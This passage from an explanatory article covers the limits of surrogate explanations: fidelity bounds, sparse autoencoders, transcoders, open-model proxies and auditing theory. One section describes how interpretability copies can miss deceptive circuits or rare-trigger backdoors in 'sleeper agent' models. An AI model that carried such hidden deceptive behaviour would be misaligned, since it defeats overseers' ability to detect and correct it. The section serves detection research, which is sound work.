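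$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 3,000 test flows and no disagreements, the limit is 0.1%, which still allows 10,000 disagreements in 10 million flows. To reduce the limit to 10 in 10 million, the analyst would need 3 million test flows with no disagreements.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that observing no cases of a suspected side effect doesn't show that a treatment never causes it. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that works at any confidence level. At 99% confidence, it gives a limit of about 4.6/n, or 0.15% for 3,000 inputs.

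The 0.1% limit applies to all flows together. If one flow in 2,000 is an attack, a surrogate could disagree with the detector on every attack and still be within the limit. An analyst who wants the same limit for attacks needs 3,000 attack flows in the test.

The inputs must also be independent. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit each of the 24 flawed models three times. The three runs for a model always agreed on whether there was a planted flaw to report, so Liu and Yang treated the 72 runs as 24 independent observations. Network captures can be much more repetitive. If an attack tool produces 100 nearly identical flows in each of 30 sessions, the 3,000 flows count as about 30 independent tests, and the limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%.

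Finally, the test inputs must not be used to choose the surrogate. TRUSTEE keeps the most faithful of 50 trees in each round, so the selected tree's score is partly luck, and the analyst should measure its fidelity again on new records.

### When the traffic changes

The 3/n limit holds only for the distribution the test inputs came from. Let P be that distribution and Q the distribution in deployment. The total variation distance between them, TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

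Let A be the set of inputs on which the surrogate and the target model disagree. The difference between Q(A) and P(A) can't exceed the largest difference for any set, so

$$Q(A)\le P(A)+\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

If disagreement is at most 0.1% on the test distribution and the distance between the test and deployment distributions is 0.05, disagreement in deployment is at most 5.1%. If the distance is 0.9, the bound is 90.1%, which is nearly useless. If the distributions don't overlap, the bound is at least 100%, so it gives no information.

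A better proof would not fix this, because total disagreement can occur. The two detectors described earlier agree only when no TCP flag is set, so they would disagree on every flow in a network where every flow has a flag set. The altered VPN samples come close to this extreme. They combined VPN traffic with three bytes from non-VPN samples, and the original data probably contained no such combination.

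The distance is often hard to estimate. For the 16-feature detector, an analyst could count how often each of the 1,024 possible inputs occurs on each network, add up the absolute differences between the two frequencies, and halve the total. With more features, it is hard to show that the distance is small, though a single feature can be enough to show that it is large. If a port category appears in 40% of flows on one network and 0.1% on another, the distance is at least 0.399 whatever the other features are. But the bound requires an upper limit, which depends on every feature at once. The distance can also be large for trivial reasons. If one meter rounds durations to even numbers of microseconds and another to odd numbers, the two distributions don't overlap, even if the traffic is otherwise identical.

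Measuring fidelity directly on deployment traffic is usually better, and it doesn't require true labels because fidelity compares only the outputs of the two models. An analyst with unlabelled flows from the new network can run both models on them and count the disagreements. The 3/n limit then applies to the new network, at least until its traffic changes.

### Whether local explanations fit unseen inputs

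LIME can always generate more altered copies of an input, so it has little risk of overfitting them. Some other methods, such as MAPLE, fit all their local explanations to the same finite set of real inputs, giving more weight to those near the input they are explaining. This avoids unrealistic copies, but each explanation may depend on very few inputs and overfit them.

Li, Nagarajan and colleagues proved a bound on this overfitting in *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020). To measure error, they take a real input x, pick a nearby point x′, and test how well the explanation built for x′ predicts f(x). They call the average squared error "mirrored neighbourhood fidelity" (MNF), though despite the name, lower values are better. Since x is always a real input, MNF doesn't reward explanations for fitting the target model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs.

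For an explanation system fitted to m records, the bound states that, with high probability,

$$\text{test MNF}\le\text{train MNF}+O\big(\rho\,R\,\ln m\big).$$

R measures how easily the class of simple explanations can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The factor ρ measures how little the neighbourhoods of the records overlap. It is 1 if all the neighbourhoods are the same and √m if none overlap. When none overlap, ρ cancels the benefit of more records.

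Li and colleagues show that ρ is 1/√q in the simple case where every neighbourhood covers the same share q of the data. The ratio ρ/√m is then 1/√(qm), where qm is the number of records in each neighbourhood. With 10,000 records and neighbourhoods of 1%, each neighbourhood has 100 records and the ratio is 0.1. If each has only one record, the ratio is 1. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, likewise note that an explanation for a tiny neighbourhood has very little data to learn from. Wider neighbourhoods solve this problem but make it harder for a straight line to fit the target model, which raises the training error.

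In experiments with neural networks on public regression datasets, Li and colleagues found neighbourhood widths at which ρ grew only about as fast as m^0.2 and the error didn't rise sharply. At that rate, ten times as many records would roughly halve ρ/√m. The gap between training and test error also shrank on most datasets as the neighbourhoods widened.

The bound applies to the average over all inputs, so an individual explanation can still be poor. For images and other data with many features, practical neighbourhoods hardly overlap, and the bound becomes trivial. The bound also assumes that the records and the unseen inputs come from the same distribution, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a detector that is moved to another network.

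### Matching the model and matching the task

Fidelity limits how much a surrogate's accuracy can differ from the target model's. For classifiers, the two accuracies on the same inputs can't differ by more than the share of inputs on which the models disagree. If a detector is 95% accurate and a tree agrees with it on 99% of flows, the tree must be between 94% and 96% accurate. For numerical outputs, the two accuracies can differ much more, even when R² seems high.

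*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) measures fidelity with a "linearity score", the R² of the best linear surrogate for a network's outputs. On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the score was 0.92. Against the actual costs, the network had an R² of 0.87, a linear model trained directly on the costs had 0.78, and the surrogate had only 0.67. The surrogate missed 8% of the variance in the network's outputs, about as much as the network's 0.09 advantage in R² over the direct linear model. A surrogate can therefore score 0.92 and still lose that whole advantage.

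The surrogate's much lower score than the direct linear model's is harder to explain. If both were exact least-squares fits to the data used for scoring, the difference of 0.11 could come only from errors in the network that a linear correction would remove. That correction would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to 0.98, which seems implausibly high. More likely, the surrogate was not the best linear fit on that data. Craven and Shavlik's results with TREPAN showed that training on a network's outputs doesn't always reduce accuracy.

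Eshbaugh's second test used California house prices. Eshbaugh trained the network only on homes in the middle 80% of the income range, then tested it on that range and on both tails. The errors below are root mean squared errors against the actual prices.

| Income range | Linearity score | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
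| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

The fidelity score was nearly the same for the middle and highest incomes, but the neural network's error was 79% larger for the highest. The surrogate was more accurate than the neural network for that group. The score couldn't show this increase in error because it is calculated without the actual prices. For the same reason, a tree can remain faithful to an intrusion detector that has stopped working on a new computer network.

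Eshbaugh attributes the low score in the lowest income range to the network's highly nonlinear behaviour. The network's predictions may also vary less among homes in that range, which would lower R² even if the surrogate's errors were no larger.

An analyst auditing a detector needs a surrogate that reproduces its mistakes, but someone who wants to replace the detector with a tree needs to know the tree's accuracy, which requires labelled traffic from deployment. Fidelity is even weaker evidence about the world that the data describe. GPT-6 Astra used the eight stroke models without planted flaws to list 601 unexpected relationships between patients' characteristics and outcomes. Liu and Yang tested these relationships on patients who joined the trial later, and only 11% held, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs. When they first discarded the relationships that failed a check on the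 training data, 33% of the rest held, about the same as the 30% for relationships that an ordinary regression found without the models.

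## Simplified copies of language models

An analyst who has a neural network's weights can record its internal values on any input, so an explanation can use more than the network's outputs. But a language model has too many internal values to read one by one, so researchers often fit a simpler substitute to them and study that. They fit it on text that somebody chose, which means the explanation again depends on a query set.

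### A transformer that matches brackets

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested how simplified copies of language models behave on new kinds of input in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens, such as words or characters, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers let each position draw information from earlier positions. To do this, a layer computes a query vector at the current position and a key vector at every position it can draw on, then gives the most weight to the positions whose keys best match the query.

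The task was to predict closing brackets in sequences such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second attention layer in three ways. In one copy, they kept only the directions that account for most of the variation in the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences. In another, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a few cluster centres, fitted to the same sequences. In the third, they gave all the attention to the best-matching position, which required no data.

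They then compared each copy with the original on familiar bracket patterns, on new patterns and on deeper nesting. When it kept only four directions, the first copy made the same prediction as the original on nearly 100% of the familiar patterns. On new patterns the original was still almost always right, but the copy often disagreed with it, so an analyst who studied the copy would have underestimated the network. The third copy matched the original everywhere except on deeper nesting, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the copy did slightly better, which would have led an analyst to overestimate the network.

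Larger transformers trained on Java code gave similar results. Simplified copies matched the original less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The largest gaps came when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention component reduced agreement on the characters in these names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

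A direction that a simplified copy discards can matter on new inputs. Suppose a network computes two internal numbers, a and b, and outputs "yes" when a + b is positive. On the analyst's inputs, both are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for a and 0.1 for b. A copy that keeps only a retains 99% of the variance and agrees with the network on 97% of those inputs. If b's standard deviation rises to 1 on new inputs, agreement drops to 75%.

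Fitting the copy to more varied inputs would help in this case. Friedman and colleagues expect that it would also reduce some of the gaps they found, but they note that a network may represent an important feature weakly even when the data include it. Their models were small, and they simplified one component at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders and their corpus

The most common substitute for a large model's internal values is now the sparse autoencoder. It takes the vector x of a model's activations (internal values) at one layer and rebuilds it as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list:

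$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i,\qquad \text{loss}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S\big(f(x)\big).$$

Each d_i is a direction, f_i(x) is its strength, and S penalises having many non-zero strengths. Researchers call the entries of the list "features" or "latents", and "latent" avoids confusion with a model's input features. They choose a label for a latent, such as "taste sensations", by looking at the texts that activate it.

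Like LIME or an extracted tree, a sparse autoencoder is fitted to a chosen set of inputs. It uses sparse sums to approximate the activations that a text corpus produces, and training minimises the squared error. The latents it learns therefore depend on the corpus as well as the model. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that autoencoders become organised around the most common short word sequences and reconstruct frequent ones more accurately. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that, in toy models, the learned latents mix concepts that tend to occur together in the data.

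The autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activations is also incomplete. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list every London borough, while an autoencoder with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them. A linear function of the activations can also predict part of the reconstruction error, which suggests that the error contains directions the autoencoder could have learned but didn't.

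A standard score called "loss recovered" can make the remaining error look small. Researchers measure how much the model's next-token prediction loss rises when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and compare this with the rise when the activations are set to zero. Suppose the average loss is 2.0 normally, 2.5 with the reconstruction and 12 with zeros. The score is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%, but a rise of 0.5 means that the model typically gives the correct token only about 61% of its former probability.

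O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders on 195,000 medical questions and compared them with Gemma Scope, a set of general-purpose autoencoders for the same Gemma 2 models. The medical autoencoders explained about 15–20% more of the variance, and their latents matched more specific clinical ideas. This is good evidence that the corpus affects what an autoencoder of a given size can represent. But about 94% of the questions came from one entrance-exam collection, so the result may not carry over even to other medical text, such as hospital notes.

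The choice of training data can also determine whether an autoencoder captures a behaviour relevant to safety. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an interim report, studied the direction in a small chat model's activations that governs whether it refuses a request. Autoencoders trained on web text couldn't rebuild that direction from a few latents, while one trained on chat data did better. An analyst who had only the autoencoders trained on web text might have concluded that the model had no compact representation of refusal.

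The latents themselves also change with the random seed, which makes it harder to tell how much they change with the corpus. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. The autoencoders shared only 30% of their latents. A difference between autoencoders trained on two corpora is therefore weak evidence that the corpus affects the latents unless it exceeds the difference between two seeds.

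Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, measured how the corpus affects this instability. They trained pairs of autoencoders with different seeds on text the model had generated and on three collections of instructions that they expected to be unfamiliar to the Pythia models they used. They matched the latents of each pair one to one and counted a latent as shared if its direction and that of its match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

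| Training text | Latents shared, Pythia 1.4B | Latents shared, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca instructions | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The pattern supports their view that unfamiliar text makes latents less reproducible, although two of the three differences for the smaller model are negligible. In the comparison with web text, however, autoencoders for all five models shared more latents when trained on the Pile, a large public text collection, than when trained on the model's own output. For the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, the shares were 10.7% with the Pile and 9.1% with its own output.

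A latent can also fail on new text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tested latents related to whether a question is answerable and found that they transferred inconsistently to other datasets.

### Transcoders: copying a computation

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer's activations contain. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse list to predict a layer's output from its input, so it can replace the layer's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) tested transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders. Researchers use transcoders to trace circuits, the chains of latents through which a model reaches an output.

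A substitute for a computation can produce the same outputs by a different method, a kind of error that doesn't arise in a description of activations. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each number in its input. The network handles each number separately, with one unit for positive values and one for negative values. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same units. When one input, with 1 in its first three places and 0 elsewhere, made up about 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra latent that detected this input and produced its whole output at once.

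The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because handling the repeated input properly takes three active latents, while the memorised version takes one. The output is still right, but the mechanism has changed. In the original network, slightly raising the first input changes only the first output. The memorising latent responds to the sum of the first three inputs, so raising any one of them raises all three outputs.

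Olah found that penalising this kind of mismatch, measured by how each output responds to small changes in each input, largely removed the memorising latent. He presents the work as preliminary, and the toy network does not show how often real transcoders memorise in this way.

Some of these errors would remain even with more varied data. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies transcoders whose latents can write directly to several later layers. Its toy network takes four yes-or-no inputs and decides whether both a differs from b and c differs from d. One layer makes the two comparisons and the next combines them. The transcoder matched the network's behaviour but went from the inputs to the final answer in a single step, because skipping the intermediate result activates fewer latents. An analyst could check all 16 possible inputs and find no wrong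 answer.

### Open models in place of closed ones

Many widely used language models are closed, meaning outsiders can send them text but can't inspect their weights. Outside researchers often study an open model instead and hope the findings carry over. Chlenski and colleagues tested when this is reasonable, using eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families and four sets of questions with fixed answer choices (BoolQ, ANLI, WinoGrande and RACE).

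They compare models at three main levels. At the observational level, they check whether two models give similar log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. At the causal level, they check whether deleting the same piece of the prompt changes the two models' log-odds similarly. At the structural level, they compare internal values, which requires both models to be open. They also test whether an open model's internals predict a closed model's response to deletions.

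Most of the scores are r², the share of variation in one model's values explained by a straight-line fit to the other model's values. The table gives medians over pairs of models for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with whole sentences deleted.

| Level | What the two models share | Median r² |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Causal | Change in log-odds after a deletion | 0.451 |
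| Structural | Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
| Structural | Size of the internal change after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Structural | Alignment of that change with the answer | 0.201 |

The attention scores could easily mislead. Two models can attend to the same sentences almost identically, yet one model's average attention explains only about 0.2% of the variation in another model's response to deletions.

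Across all the datasets, agreement on predictions exceeded agreement on attributions in 360 of 385 comparisons. Part of this gap arises because r² for predictions is high whenever both models give high log-odds to true statements and low log-odds to false ones, even if their confidence within each group is unrelated. Median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions among questions whose correct answer was "true", and 0.407 and 0.429 among those whose correct answer was "false". Within these groups the gap nearly disappears, but only because agreement on predictions falls. Attribution agreement remains far below the 0.913 or more that a model reached with itself on repeated runs.

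An open model can still help explain a closed one on some prompts. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B to predict which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where a single sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the prediction was correct 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the rest, it was correct 47% of the time. The study excluded the Claude and GPT-5 families because the necessary probabilities aren't available for them, and it didn't cover open-ended writing.

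### What "over 90% fidelity" means

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*. They wanted to reduce the cost of LIME and KernelSHAP, which can take 1,000 queries per explanation. At that rate, explaining 50 examples with GPT-4o costs more than $100. They built the explanations from small open models instead, and report over 90% fidelity at about 11% of the cost.

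Liu and colleagues' measure differs from the one Chlenski and colleagues used in three ways. It counts how often a linear model fitted to the small model's answers predicts the large model's output on altered copies of the prompt, rather than comparing attributions. It is also relative, because they divide that accuracy by the accuracy of an explanation built from the large model itself. Finally, it covers only prompts on which both models give the same answer. For other prompts, their program builds the explanation from the large model.

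Two models can predict the same labels with very different attributions. Suppose a review contains three favourable words, and a large model and its small copy both call the review positive as long as at least one of those words remains. The large model's score is −0.5 plus 3, 1 and 1 for the words that are present, while the small model's is −0.5 plus 1, 1 and 3. The models agree on all eight versions of the review that can be made by keeping or removing each word, so the small model's accuracy in predicting the large model's labels is 100%. However, the correlation between their attributions is −0.5, which gives an r² of 0.25.

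Dividing by the large model's own result also raises the figure. If 75% of the altered copies get the same label and the large model's own explanation predicts 80% correctly, an explanation that always gives the common label scores 75/80, or 94%. A small model passes the screening test only if its explanations appear to reach at least 90% of the large model's fidelity, so a result above 90% for the models that pass largely follows from the test itself.

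Differences in the models' answers explain only part of the disagreement between their attributions. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models answered correctly, median agreement rose to 0.559 for "true" and 0.508 for "false".

Liu and colleagues ran more informative, practical tests, using explanations to remove unhelpful examples from prompts while keeping most of GPT-4o's accuracy. With explanations from small models, they could remove 91.7% as many examples as with GPT-4o's own explanations. Random removal achieved about 76%, so the small models' explanations gave roughly two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's did. They did better at finding deliberately harmful examples. On one sentiment dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy recovered to 94.0% with the small models' explanations, 94.2% with its own and 87.1% with random removal. Explanations from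 small models can therefore be good enough for a task when an analyst can check whether it succeeded.

### When a copy contains no deceptive mechanism

Safety claims about a language model are often hard to check using a simplified copy. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers who look for a circuit that produces deception in an interpretable substitute for the model and find none. The original could still have one, because two networks can give the same output through different internal steps. The researchers can conclude only that they found no such circuit in the substitute.

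A sparse autoencoder can miss a mechanism that activates only after a rare phrase. If the phrase isn't in the training corpus, leaving the mechanism out adds nothing to the reconstruction error, so training doesn't favor learning it. Incomplete searches can also miss mechanisms. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of an analysis that covers 30% of a model's computations, where the deceptive circuit lies in the other 70%. They recommend stating the coverage, for example by reporting that no deception circuit appeared among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores.

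Internal analysis can still help find deception. Barez and colleagues cite work that used activations to detect hidden behaviour in "sleeper agents", models with deceptive behaviour that standard tests of outputs miss. But a positive finding is easier to confirm than a negative one. Researchers who find a suspicious latent in a copy can alter the corresponding activations in the original and see whether its behaviour changes, while those who find none don't know which activations to alter.

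Barez and colleagues propose interchange interventions to test whether a copy shares the original's mechanism. The analyst runs the original on two inputs, inserts an internal value from one run into the other, and checks whether the copy correctly predicts the new output. Suppose the toy network with two comparisons answers "no" in one run because a equals b and c differs from d. Inserting the result "a differs from b" from another run changes the network's answer to "yes". The single-step transcoder bypasses that intermediate result, so it wrongly predicts that the answer will stay "no", an error that testing on all 16 ordinary inputs would not reveal.

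Researchers can also train copies to pass such tests. Barez and colleagues suggest a theoretical limit on how much a copy's computation can differ from the original's at a given reconstruction error, but nobody has yet established a limit that would settle whether the two computations match. Interchange interventions still require the analyst to choose inputs. If no chosen input contains the phrase that activates a hidden mechanism, the mechanism stays inactive in every run, and swapping its values between runs changes nothing.

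## How much a local explanation can reveal in theory

Many problems with local explanations come from how they are computed, for example with too few samples, a poorly chosen bandwidth or a small background dataset. If an analyst could avoid these problems and get an exact gradient or exact Shapley values for one prediction, how much they learned about the model's outputs on other inputs would still depend on what they already knew about the model.

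### Informative explanations

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, turned this dependence into a definition. (They later retitled the paper *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*) Let F be the class of functions that the model could be, given what the analyst knows in advance. It might contain every decision tree with at most three levels of splits, or every differentiable function. The analyst first learns the prediction f(x₀) and then the explanation E(f, x₀). Each step rules out some functions:

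$$F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in F: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\},\qquad F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in F_{\text{predict}}: E(g,x_0)=E(f,x_0)\}.$$

Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative only if F_explain has a lower Rademacher complexity than F_predict, because an explanation can rule out a few functions and still reveal little. For example, a decision tree's gradient is zero almost everywhere, so learning that it is zero at x₀ rules out only trees with a boundary exactly at x₀.

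Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of functions can fit random labels. Draw n inputs, toss a fair coin to label each one +1 or −1, and find the function in the class whose outputs best match the labels. The complexity is the average quality of this best match:

$$R_n(G)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{g\in G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i)\Big],$$

where σᵢ is the label of input xᵢ. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a complexity of 1 means that the class can fit any labels. A class with only one function has a complexity of 0, because random labels match it no better than chance.

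For example, suppose the analyst knows that the model is a straight line with a slope between −1 and 1, and learns that f(0) = 0. Inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and n is 1. For an input x, the largest possible product of the line's output and the label is |x|, so the complexity is the average of |x|, which is 0.5. Learning the gradient at 0 then leaves only one possible line, so the complexity falls to 0. But if the analyst knows only that the model is differentiable and has outputs between −1 and 1, the complexity is 1 both before and after the analyst learns the gradient.

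### Why a gradient reveals so little

The proof for differentiable functions is short. Draw n inputs from a continuous distribution. With probability 1, none of them is exactly x₀, so there is a gap between x₀ and the nearest one. Let g be a function that has the right value at x₀ and fits the random labels. Its slope at x₀ may be wrong, but a small correction fixes that. With one feature, the corrected function is

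$$h(x)=g(x)+c\,(x-x_0)\,b\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{s}\right).$$

Here c is the change in slope needed, and b is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and falls to 0 at a distance of 1. The width s is smaller than the gap. The added term is zero at x₀ but has slope c there, so h has the right value and gradient at x₀. At the sampled inputs h equals g, so it fits the labels equally well. Knowing the gradient therefore rules out none of the label patterns that were possible before.

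With s = 0.001, a correction that changes the slope from +1 to −1 changes no output by more than 0.002. Günther and colleagues also prove that gradients are uninformative for functions that stay close to a straight line but may wiggle around it. Gradients at more points don't help, because the same correction works near each point.

Limiting the model's steepness does not solve the problem, because the correction needs only a sudden change of slope. Limiting curvature as well does make the gradient informative. Suppose the slope at x₀ is −1 and can't change by more than β per unit of distance. As x increases from x₀, the output is then guaranteed to stay below f(x₀) up to a distance of 2/β, which is 2 if β is 1 but 0.0002 if β is 10,000. The gradient counts as informative in both cases, and Günther and colleagues leave open which values of β are low enough for practical use.

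### Shapley values, anchors and counterfactuals

Exact interventional Shapley values depend on the model's outputs far from x₀, but only through its mean output and its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. If the features are continuous, a random input has zero probability of sharing a value with x₀. A deep enough tree can therefore put each sampled input in a leaf so small that no input in the leaf shares a value with x₀. The tree can then fit any labels on the sample without changing the Shapley values at x₀.

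The result holds even for sums of one-feature functions, if each function can be a deep tree. In such models, Shapley values give each feature's exact contribution relative to its average. But the contribution of a duration of 1.5 seconds doesn't determine the contribution of 1.6 seconds.

A counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different label. Most programs look for a nearby counterfactual but don't prove that it is the nearest. The table summarises when Günther and colleagues found the main methods informative.

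| Explanation | Uninformative if the analyst knows only that the model is | Informative if the analyst also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | differentiable | limits on steepness and curvature |
| Interventional SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a decision tree of any depth | a limit on depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | a decision tree of any depth, or differentiable | a limit on depth, or a limit on steepness and the score at the counterfactual |

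The proof that SHAP is informative for trees of depth K uses at least 2^K sampled inputs. That is 8 inputs at depth 3 but more than a billion at depth 30, so limiting the depth helps much less when the limit is large.

How informative SHAP is also depends on the data distribution. Günther and colleagues consider functions that are constant on each cell of a known grid. If the data can fall in every cell, SHAP is informative for large enough samples. If two features always match, SHAP can be uninformative even for these functions, because changing the function's outputs for inputs that never occur can produce the required Shapley values without changing any real prediction.

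### How demanding the definition is

An anchor with 99% precision is useful by most standards, because an analyst can reasonably expect the same label for the next input that satisfies its rule, provided that input comes from the same distribution. Yet the anchor counts as uninformative when the model could be a tree of any depth, because Rademacher complexity is calculated using the function that fits best after the inputs are drawn. The 1% of exceptions can therefore fall exactly where the inputs are. In practice, a model is usually fixed before the next input arrives.

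Exact Shapley values also always give some information, because they add up to f(x₀) minus the model's mean output. Günther and colleagues' claim that users cannot deduce "any tangible information" from such explanations is therefore too strong for anchors and SHAP. Their theorems support only the narrower conclusion that these explanations can't guarantee the model's output on a particular new input unless the analyst knows more about the model.

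The theorems also assume continuous features, so they don't apply directly to the 16-feature traffic detector, whose inputs are all zeros and ones.

### Explanations certified over a region

An anchor with a precision of exactly 100% is informative however complex the model is, because it shows that the label is the same throughout a region with non-negligible probability. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because every input closer to x₀ must have the same label as x₀.

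Günther and colleagues propose a similar guarantee for other methods. An explanation is locally stable, with radius r and constant δ, if the explanations of any two inputs within r of x₀ differ by at most δ times the distance between the inputs. For gradients, this limits curvature near x₀, so a stable gradient is informative even if the analyst otherwise knows only a limit on steepness. But someone has to certify r and δ, and sampling can't do this because the explanation could change suddenly between the sampled points. For a neural network, certification requires either a proof about the whole region, using methods such as the optimisation methods that Vidal and Ferry survey, or a network built to have limited curvature.

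A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of what a person might receive. A decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan, and the counterfactual suggests raising savings to 100 marks. The explanation card adds that larger savings would work too, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account. It also notes that housing has no effect on the prediction but a change of job might. Finally, it describes a group of similar applicants who would get the same advice.

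An applicant could not learn any of this from the counterfactual alone, but might well assume that saving more could do no harm. However, the example uses a decision tree, whose branches already define regions with constant outputs, so it is weak evidence that a lender could produce an equally useful card for a large neural network.

### Auditing somebody else's explanations

A recipient may also doubt that the explanation is honest. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask how many examples an outside auditor needs to check a provider's explanations. The auditor receives n random inputs, each with the model's label and an explanation, but can't choose the inputs or inspect the model. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. For an anchor, the region is the box defined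 by the rule, and the classifier gives every input in it the same label. SHAP doesn't fit this framework because it doesn't specify a region.

Suppose that, according to one explanation, the detector labels flows with fewer than 50 packets "benign". Another flow in the sample with 30 packets and the label "attack" is inconsistent with that explanation. Some inconsistency is acceptable, so the auditor sets a threshold γ, for example 10%, and calls an explanation bad if it gives the wrong label for more than that share of its region. The auditor wants to estimate the share of bad explanations.

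An explanation can be checked only if other sampled inputs fall in its region. Let λ be the share of the data distribution in the smallest region, and let ε be the allowed error, both in the estimate and as a proportion of γ. With the constants from Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's proof, the lower bound is

$$n_{\text{low}}=\frac{1}{2592\,\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-8\varepsilon}}.$$

Any auditor with n_low inputs or fewer has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong with probability at least one third. The proof constructs two kinds of model. At ε = 0.01, about 50% of explanations are bad for one kind and 54% for the other, but the two kinds are statistically indistinguishable unless some region contains at least 24 sampled inputs.

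The upper bound comes from a procedure in which the auditor splits the sample in two and checks each explanation from the first part against the inputs from the second part that fall in its region. Ignoring logarithmic factors, this works with about 1/ε² + 1/(λγ²ε²) inputs.

For example, suppose a detector has d independent features and each region covers half of every feature's distribution, so λ is 1/2^d. Suppose also that ε is 0.01, γ is 10%, and the auditor wants to succeed with 95% probability.

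| Features | Share of flows in each region | Audit can fail with up to | Audit is sure to reach 95% with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in a million | 13,000 flows | 1.9 × 10¹⁴ flows |
| 30 | 1 in 1.1 billion | 7.8 million flows | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ flows |
| 40 | 1 in 1.1 trillion | 4.6 billion flows | 1.9 × 10²⁰ flows |

The two bounds differ by a factor of more than ten billion, so neither is a good estimate of how many flows an auditor would need. But both grow almost in proportion to 1/λ. A more practical calculation gives a figure between them. With 20 features, an auditor would need about 105 million flows on average to get 100 other flows in one particular region.

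Larger regions would make auditing easier, but simple explanations often fail in them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg illustrate this with data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. They argue that a linear explanation in a ball around a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or cover an exponentially small share of the data.

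Their preprint puts that share of inputs at no more than 3^(1−d), where d is the number of features. However, the printed proof wrongly assumes that a 60° cap covers at most that fraction of a sphere in d dimensions. In three dimensions, the cap covers a quarter of the sphere, while the formula gives a ninth. With the cap's true size, the share still falls exponentially as features are added, but more slowly, reaching about one input in 740,000 with 78 features.

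An auditor who could query the model would need far fewer inputs, mainly because they wouldn't have to wait for inputs to fall in the right region. By the 3/n rule, testing 300 independent inputs from a region and finding no disagreements would put an upper bound of about 1% on the explanation's error rate there, however small λ is. The auditor would still need realistic inputs from that region, and the provider would have to allow the queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditing requires a third party with more access to the model, and that groups of users can't do it alone.

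### Impossibility theorems for attribution

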